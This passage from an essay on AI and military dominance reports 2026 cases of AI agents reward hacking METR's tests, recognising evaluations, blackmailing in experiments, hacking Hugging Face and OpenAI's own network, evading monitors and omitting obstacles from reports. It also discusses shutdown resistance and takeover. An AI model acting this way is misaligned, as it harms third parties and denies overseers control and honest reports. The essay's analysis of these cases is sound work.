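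Simple arithmetic supports the claim that errors from a wrong objective compound. Suppose a logistics program makes 100 fuel deliveries, each 10 tonnes too large or too small at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 100 tonnes. If a wrong objective makes every delivery 10 tonnes too small, the total is off by 1,000 tonnes. But ordinary faults can also push in one direction, and a steady shortage is easier to spot than a random one. Compounding is most dangerous when the system also hides the shortage or works around attempts to fix it.

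### How cheating inflates an estimate of strength

A government can only plan around AI's abilities if it knows what they are. METR tries to measure them with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon is not how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

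GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of METR's tasks. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code to expose the hidden tests. METR got very different results depending on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
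| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 0.3 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 1.8 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Nearly 7 |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

A military planner who relied on the highest figure would expect the model to complete half of all tasks that take a person 270 hours. Suppose the true horizon is 11.3 hours, and the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. If the planner ordered 100 cyber operations that would each take a person 270 hours, he would expect 50 to succeed, but only about four would. He might also have moved the human specialists to other work.

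His estimate would probably be worst for the longest operations. When METR left out runs that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could be too low, because it counts every cheat as a failure even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. It could also be too high, if METR missed some of the cheating. The highest figure is still informative for some cyber operations, because some of the cheating took skill, and a model that can find hidden source code might be useful for espionage. It isn't informative for most military work, where there is no hidden solution to find.

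To score a rehearsal of a submarine hunt, a navy has to record where its own submarines are. An AI agent that got into that file could report every submarine's location without being any good at searching. The navy could keep the file on a separate computer, but it would first have to realise that the agent might look for it. A government that believed the resulting score might think it could carry out a disarming strike when it couldn't. A rival might also believe the score, and back down or put its missiles on alert.

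### Models that recognise a test

Better scoring doesn't help if the model behaves differently during the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this in 2025, when it behaved worse after Anthropic suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

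Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would misbehave when unwatched. It runs a test that catches 95 per cent of such models and passes all the others. If the model passes, the chance that it would misbehave falls to about 0.6 per cent. But suppose a misbehaving model would recognise the test four times in five, and behave well whenever it did. A pass would lower the chance only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. More tests would help only if they were different enough that a model which recognised one would not recognise the rest.

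Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In June 2025, Anthropic put leading models in a simulated company where they could read employees' emails. In one scenario, the models discovered that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly blackmailed him to avoid being shut down. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in ordinary use. But OpenAI found that even in conversations representative of real use, GPT-5 sometimes made claims that its own written reasoning contradicted, such as saying it had done things it hadn't.

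METR is somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour. Because OpenAI noticed and reported the cheating, METR thinks worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power, would probably have come to light too. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This worry has some basis, since OpenAI reported cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

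A buyer therefore can't tell from a clean record alone whether a model has improved or learned to hide its faults. One way around this is to test the safeguards instead of the model. CNAS recommends exercises in which people play a misaligned AI, with the same access to email and code, and try to do harm without getting caught. The results don't depend on how the real model behaves in tests, but the people have to anticipate whatever the model might do, which becomes harder as models become more capable.

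### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents pursued the wrong aim together for several days while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. The instructions ruled out any other method. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet, though it could install software from an internal store.

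Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later identified 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

Stuck agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and stopped, but they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

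That search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials left exposed online. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of one research cluster before its security staff traced the activity on 19 and 20 July.

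The agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

METR used AI tools to read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The tools classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 gave helping other agents as a motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents aimed to pass the test, and nothing in the published evidence suggests a plan to harm Hugging Face.

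Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system and ask for access. But ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents. METR found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but found none that actually alerted one.

These findings have limits. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though about 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of Sol (nearly all the rest were copies of a research model OpenAI never intended to release). It also had no time to check the motives in detail. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the training that produced the behaviour and the later attack on OpenAI itself.

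OpenAI examined the training and found that cheating of this type, such as searching for hidden files, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. Reward hacking usually develops this way, but here it continued outside the test and into another company's computers.

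The intrusion also supports CNAS's point about compounding errors. One agent's request for help led a group of agents to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. But the agents also got in each other's way, and their most ambitious plans failed.

In a war, an enemy who got onto a message board like the one these agents used might be able to give agents orders. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

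People who think control is enough can also find support in the intrusion, because OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it used for customers. When it later tested agents on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own claims, made with hindsight. Still, the operators did eventually stop the agents and lock the research model away, so this serious failure of control did not become a lasting loss of it.

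OpenAI's staff had missed earlier chances. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. Better safeguards would have needed people to turn them on and understand the warnings.

### What the failures cost in lost use

In 2026, developers lost time and products to misalignment, as we would expect if it made AI less useful to its owners. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". At the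 end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed.

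OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood disclosed a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

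OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November to replace the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay was therefore between two and seven weeks.

If a state led its nearest rival by six months, an 11-day pause would use up 6 per cent of that lead, and a seven-week delay about a quarter. This matters but wouldn't decide a race by itself. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they lost only the improvement. Some of the time also went into improving security, which a military would want anyway.

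Misaligned models also kept doing useful work. METR, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which Sol had taken part. The agents read more than a thousand very long records and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes, and one described plainly deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was deceptive. But METR says people could not have done the job in the time available without them. A ministry could use a model in the same way to sort captured documents, as long as experts checked the important findings.

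Newer models may also be improving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also passed a test that Sol often failed. The test, which the company based on the Hugging Face incident, checks whether models exceed their authorised target. If this trend continues, misalignment might turn out to be an engineering problem that developers solve as they go along.

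But Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The results still make Astra's better record less reassuring, because METR was worried about models that show fewer faults while getting better at hiding them.

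GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was better at evading monitors in some of them and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its reporting, and has not said how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with it. Such omissions could get a commander into serious trouble even if the assistant never disobeyed him, for example if it reported that a road was open but didn't mention a broken bridge.

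## The argument that dominance presupposes control

The misbehaving agents of 2026 cost their developers weeks of delay, but the developers could stop them in the end. An AI able to disarm a great power might be much harder to stop. Several writers argue that a state therefore can't count on gaining dominance from AI that it can't control. None of them sets the argument out in quite this form, but put together it has four premises:

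- Only a system that can defeat a great power's defences, including its nuclear forces, gives decisive advantage.
- A system that can do this could also defeat its owner's defences.
- The advantage is decisive only if capability leaps ahead very fast, which is also when the owner's control is weakest.
- A system that its owner can't control gives the owner nothing.

The last premise is enough to establish that dominance requires control. The others explain why the owner can't take control for granted.

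### From a warning to a flat denial

Katzke and Futerman make the most cautious version of the argument. They claim only that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is greater if it would give decisive advantage than if it wouldn't, and take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. The damage would be greater because a system able to overwhelm the world's armed forces would threaten its own country too. Loss of control would also be more likely. To be decisive, the system would have to beat today's armies, every other advanced AI of its time, and any plausible alliance of armies and AIs. They think this implies extremely fast improvement, perhaps because AI has taken over AI research. Control methods might not work on a system many times more capable than the one they were made for, and developers would have little time to find new ones.

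Rendall and colleagues make this argument in terms of international relations. A state with superintelligence might end the anarchy among states by placing itself at the top. But if the AI escaped control, "it might itself become the hierarch". They don't claim to know that this would happen, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

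The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, is much more certain. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he writes that states racing for human-level AI assume they will be able to control it and that it will make them more powerful. He expects such AI to be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", even if it never rebels. A commander whose enemy uses AI to make faster decisions would have to do the same. The AI would keep giving good advice, but he would understand less and less of the reasoning behind it, until all he did was click "yes, go ahead".

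The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argues in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) that a misaligned AI is "just as useless as a misaligned nuclear missile", and compares it to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. In its example, a government asks a misaligned AI to hack an enemy's servers, but the AI might hack the government's own servers instead because that is the easiest way to take control of its own reward.

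This claim is too strong for present systems, which do useful work despite their misalignment. It also treats a factual error, such as confusing North Korea with Italy, as a failure of alignment.

A weapon can be worth having even if it sometimes hits its owner. In October 1944 the submarine USS *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, yet the US Navy went on using that type of torpedo. But a circling torpedo could sink only one submarine, while the owner of an AI able to defeat a great power might lose everything the first time the AI turned on them. The comparison with the missile therefore becomes more apt as AI becomes more powerful.

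### Whether one system has to do it all

A state might gain decisive advantage from several narrower systems, none of which could defeat its owner. One program might find enemy submarines and another plan the attack on them, with officers combining the results. The program that finds submarines couldn't overthrow a government even if that were its goal. The power to disarm the enemy would belong to the programs and officers together.

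Aguirre accepts part of this. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. *Keep the Future Human* also describes composite systems whose parts each fall well short of human-level general AI. The whole is highly capable, and people keep strict control of it. A disarming strike would require great intelligence at a few tasks and perhaps an hour of autonomy, but not much generality.

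One reply is that Katzke and Futerman require the advantage to hold against other advanced AI. A rival with a general system might keep changing how its submarines hid, and people using narrow tools might adapt too slowly. As with Drexler's collection of services, a program that coordinated the narrow tools might also become the single powerful system the state had tried to avoid.

Narrower systems might be enough against a rival that had no general AI of its own, if the attacker could plan most of the strike in advance. The argument's starting point is therefore plausible but not certain.

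### Beating an enemy and beating one's own operators

An AI's operators have advantages over it that an enemy lacks. They own the computers it runs on, decide what it can access, and can test copies of it in practice scenarios. An AI that beats the enemy by detecting faint underwater sounds hasn't thereby learned how to deceive its engineers.

Hardware could make it easier for operators to control an AI. Aguirre proposes chips that run a model for a limited amount of computing and then need a new licence. Operators could then stop the model by not renewing the licence, whereas an AI might block an ordinary shutdown command. The chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list. However, Aguirre proposes these measures to keep AI from becoming superintelligent, and doesn't think they would let people control a superintelligence.

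Rendall and colleagues reject the idea that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. It would have a strong incentive to prevent this, since being switched off would frustrate almost any aim. It might copy itself across the internet or talk people into leaving it on. They quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggests that it could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them achieve world domination. A state that built the AI to dominate its rivals could therefore end up arming one of them.

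Copying itself may be harder than it sounds, because a very large model needs specialised servers and somebody might notice it using them. But the AI would have an advantage over its owner that it didn't have over the enemy, because the owner would already have given it access to its systems.

The skills an AI uses against an enemy vary in how well they would work against its owner. Skill at hunting submarines carries over poorly, but skill at breaking into command networks carries over well because the owner's networks probably have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's agents showed this on a small scale when they turned from Hugging Face back to OpenAI's own network.

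The ability to shut down an AI system also helps only if its owner can use that ability in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

*Human Control* (2023) treats the same difficulty mathematically. Suppose an AI always obeys a shutdown order, and its supervisor always gives one when it is needed. The AI can still avoid shutdown by making itself so useful that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. It could even manipulate its supervisor, as long as it also did enough good. An army that had replaced its targeting staff with an AI would be in this position in the middle of a war. The army could avoid this by keeping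 some of the staff and practising without the AI, though this would make it somewhat less efficient.

### Winning before control fails

Control over an AI might be reliable enough to gain a military advantage but far too unreliable to keep it. A disarming strike might take an hour, so the owner could win before anything went wrong. But if the chance of losing control were 2 per cent a month, a government would have a 98 per cent chance of keeping control for one month and only about a 9 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years.

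The owner might also stop improving its AI at a level it could manage and spend the next few years having it design weapons. Aguirre grants that AI of roughly human ability might be manageable, since people already manage one another more or less successfully. He doubts that anyone would stop there, because competitors would keep going and the AI could help improve itself. Stopping would also give the rival more time to respond.

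More worryingly, the risk may not stay at 2 per cent. A misaligned AI might have good reason to help its owner defeat a rival, especially if the rival was building an AI that could threaten it. It might behave perfectly until the rival was defeated, so its good behaviour during the war would be little evidence of what it would do afterwards.

The state might try to switch the AI off as soon as it had won, but Aguirre observes that the winner of a race must also stop everyone else from building the same thing, or lose its lead. A defeated country would still have scientists who knew how to build weapons. Inspectors and ordinary soldiers might be able to keep a small country disarmed, but for a country the size of China the winner would probably want its AI running.

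### What an uncontrolled system might still give

An uncontrolled AI may still benefit its owner. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that such an AI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, rather than conquer or kill them. If so, its owner might gain a good deal from it, much as Britain gained from fighting alongside the Soviet Union.

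But an ally can set conditions on its help or make a deal with someone else. If the AI decides whom to help, the advantage belongs to the AI. The owner might still benefit while their interests overlapped, but it could hardly base a threat on help that the AI might withdraw.

An AI that fully shared its owner's aims is a more important exception. It would act for the owner even if nobody could command it. In his later paper *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre treats control and alignment as separate things for this sort of reason. He argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be so much faster and more complex than people that controlling it would be impossible or meaningless. (Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025) that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".)

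So the argument shows at most that a state needs either control or alignment. Most people who cite it are thinking of imperfectly aligned AI, which a state would still need to control.

It also matters whether control belongs to the AI's operators or to the state. Katzke and Futerman note that a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. This would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman would want the AI to refuse some of its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal one. Such an AI would be harder for its operators to control, but perhaps easier for the state.

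### A need for control, not for full alignment

If all its premises are true, the argument shows that a state must be able to direct and stop its AI system before the system can give it dominance. It doesn't show that the state must first solve the whole alignment problem, though people sometimes read it that way.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* lists five properties that meaningful control requires: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. None of these requires the AI's aims to match its operators' in all situations. Operators with strong enough means of control could do all five even if the AI's aims were very strange.

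The Center for AI Policy says that winning requires alignment, but it defines alignment as a guarantee that the AI will loyally pursue its owner's goals. That is closer to obedience than to full alignment, though obedience would also be hard to guarantee.

In a strike lasting an hour, even the five properties might be more than the owner needs. Officers would have no time to override single decisions, so they would have to set the limits beforehand and be able to call off the whole attack. That is fairly weak control, but it might be enough if the AI had no reason to resist it.

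### Whether control can outlast human superiority

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. This is compatible with temporary control that lasts long enough to win a war.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* gives the example of a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than he does. In what feels to him like one working day, the company does ten weeks of work. He could still set its general direction, but his instructions would often arrive too late to matter.

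In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways of varying. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't follow what the company was doing, and somebody might rewrite the bylaws.

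The law is less damaging than the fern example suggests, because its force depends on what the controller is trying to control. A driver can't direct each explosion in a car's engine but can still stop the car. Similarly, a government may not need to follow its AI's reasoning if it only wants to control whether missiles are launched. Aguirre says that the impossibility of control only "approaches" a mathematical fact, and he hopes that a general intelligence with provable safety properties might one day be built.

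Unlike a car, an AI might try to disable its own brakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that weakening people's power to override an AI would help it pursue almost any goal, even a benevolent one. The AI could do this without harming anyone, by arranging matters so that people kept a formal veto but were never able to use it.

The argument assumes that the AI sees no value in being corrected. If the AI treated an override as evidence that it had made a mistake, it would have a reason not to disable the veto.

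Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting limits it could overcome. It might do so because it genuinely valued accepting them, but then its developers would already have solved an alignment problem. It might instead have worked out for itself that keeping people's trust was useful. That would be less reassuring, since trust might stop being useful once the AI's owner had defeated everyone else.

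Once an AI can get around its supervisors, controlling it depends partly on what it wants. Control then requires some alignment, but much less than full alignment. The AI would only have to want people to be able to correct it, not share its government's views on trade, religion or the future of Taiwan. Accepting correction wouldn't prove that it wants this, though, because an AI waiting for a chance to escape control would accept correction too.

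In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. If a government ordered it to make the country safe for a century, it might propose solutions that no minister had imagined or could evaluate.

Nobody has settled whether this kind of control is achievable. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said in an interview that Tom Reed wrote up that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but he thought nobody had a strong argument that they would.

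### Control through every successor

A state that kept improving its AI would have to control each new version. Aguirre says AI companies plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. He extends the story of the fern to show what might go wrong. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every step may seem to work, but the fern gets what it wants only if the head of General Motors happens to care about ferns.

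Small risks of losing control add up over generations of AI, as they do over years. If people have a 95 per cent chance of keeping control through each new generation, they have about a 60 per cent chance of keeping it through ten. They could check each new generation and catch faults before they spread, but checking would get harder as the models improved.

Permanent dominance doesn't strictly require the winner to control every successor to its AI, because the winner could stop building successors. It could keep one AI that it understood well and use it to prevent anyone else from building a better one. The winner would then no longer have to align each new AI, but it would have to police everyone else's AI development indefinitely.

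The policing would also get harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, a ban that worked today would have to cover computers about 9,500 times less powerful in ten years. The winner would have to choose between monitoring more and more computers and improving the AI that monitored them, and improving the AI would bring back the problem of successors.

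Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned AI could later become misaligned, particularly if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems. They also worry that early success at alignment would make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made people complacent about deterrence.

### A danger to rivals either way

An AI that its owner couldn't control might still be very dangerous to other countries. A desperate government might even threaten to release it. That threat could deter an invasion, but the AI might also destroy the government that released it, so the government would have something like a nuclear deterrent rather than military superiority.

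Aguirre argues that rivals would feel threatened whether or not the AI was under control, because an uncontrolled AI threatens everyone and a controlled one threatens whichever country is behind. A rival therefore doesn't need to determine whether the AI will be controlled before deciding to act.

Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting dilemma for a country trying to build superintelligence. Rivals that can steal the work can keep up, while those that can't may attack the country's data centres and chip factories, probably before the AI is finished, since afterwards it might be too late. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. In a war game about such a race, countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. However, players in a game risk nothing, so they may be quicker to fight than real governments.

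Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they might not be able to destroy a rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. By then, the rival might no longer control that AI.

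## Accepting imperfect alignment in order to stay ahead

A government that fears a rival's AI can also rush its own into service, as the Trump administration did in 2026. On 9 January the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

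Hegseth didn't define alignment, and he may not have meant what AI researchers mean by it. Elsewhere in the strategy, the word describes policies and plans that agree with each other. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes a speech at SpaceX that month in which he made the same comparison and complained about committee cycles lasting months or years. He might have meant agreement among offices. Either meaning leads to much the same orders, though, because some of those offices test whether the AI does what people want.

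Under the strategy, the department will choose AI suppliers largely by whether they can get new models to the troops within 30 days of release. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove, along with slow contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that Congress hasn't written into law. One of the seven priority projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

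### The case for hurrying

Delay also leads to deaths. Suppose a new tool would save ten soldiers a month but its errors would kill two, and a year of testing would cut those two deaths to one. Waiting for the tests would mean 96 more deaths that year. The improved tool would then save one more soldier a month than the untested version, so the army would need another eight years to make up for the delay. The army could also use the tool while testing it.

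Some faults appear only in use. The Americans discovered how badly Maven handled snow and Russian tanks when they tried it in Ukraine, and then improved it quickly. Hegseth wants units to try new tools, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Most of the department's three million people would use AI for office work, where a mistake might waste an hour of somebody's time.

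New models can also be safer than the ones they replace. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulation, so holding back a new model may mean keeping a worse one in use. But OpenAI added its warning about Astra's reliability only after the launch, and a 30-day rule leaves outsiders little time to find such problems before soldiers depend on the model.

The calculation about the soldiers favours speed because every error is small and the army survives all of them. The answer could be very different if one error might mean losing a city or control of the AI.

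### What the president ordered

In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House gave agencies 120 days to speed up their purchases of advanced models and to submit standard methods for testing them. It also called for a test range, if Congress provides the money.

People disagree about how much this changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. In it, Vinh Nguyen, once the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, who once oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, finds more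 continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum doesn't name an office responsible for making sure that AI is reliable and controllable, or direct any money to that work. Agencies have deadlines for buying models, but no particular office has the job of stopping a model that falls short.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Under one of these policies, a company must inform the government and get its approval before disabling or materially changing a system that American forces rely on. This gives the state more control over its suppliers, and it would be hard for a general to plan a war around software that a company might switch off. But in 2026 developers were often the first to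 discover that their models misbehaved. If a developer found a dangerous fault in a model already in military use, it would have to persuade the government to let it disable or change the model.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required it to review the directive every year. The existing version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December 2026.

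The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive is less strict than many people think. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 version doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before that revision, explains that the directive never required a "human in the loop". Officials who want to develop an autonomous weapon must put it through a demanding senior review unless it is exempt. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop.

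Cyber weapons are exempt from the review, and the 2023 version kept that exemption. This was easier to defend in 2012, because nobody had agents that could break into a network by themselves. In AISI's tests, the agents that attacked real outsiders were cyber agents, so the review doesn't cover some of the systems most likely to exceed their orders.

Other plans go further than the directive. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The new doctrine describes AI starting actions while people monitor it, and states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

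On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws in time.

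The new directive will also have to define "autonomous weapon." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that people use the term for very different things. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. On that view, programs that look harmless individually could need the review when used together. Otherwise, officials could approve every program in the chain without asking how reliably the whole chain works.

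### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also called for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only advanced model on the Pentagon's most secret networks, refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

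Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February 2026. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without people, because he considered today's frontier models too unreliable for this use. He said that such weapons would put American soldiers and civilians at risk, and that they needed safeguards that did not yet exist. He supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these weapons more reliable, he wrote, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

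Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic refused to agree, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic unprecedented.

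Neither side claimed that Claude was ready to choose targets alone, but they disagreed about who should decide when it would be. The Pentagon has a reasonable point, since aircraft makers don't get to approve bombing missions, and a supplier's veto would give a state less control over a weapon it bought. But a commander can have full legal authority to use a weapon that doesn't work well enough, so a contract that allows any lawful use is no evidence that the weapon is reliable.

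Later events supported Amodei's doubts about reliability. In July, Mythos 5, a model from his own company, Anthropic, took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber tests. These events do not show that the Pentagon was wrong to want the final decision, because Anthropic's limits would not have fixed the model either.

The dispute did little to slow the military's use of AI. American forces used Claude in the Iran campaign while the Pentagon was punishing its maker. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. But Kane and Chaudhry note that it did not add staff or testing facilities to match. It now has eight companies' models to check, and each model may change every few months.

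### What the auditors found

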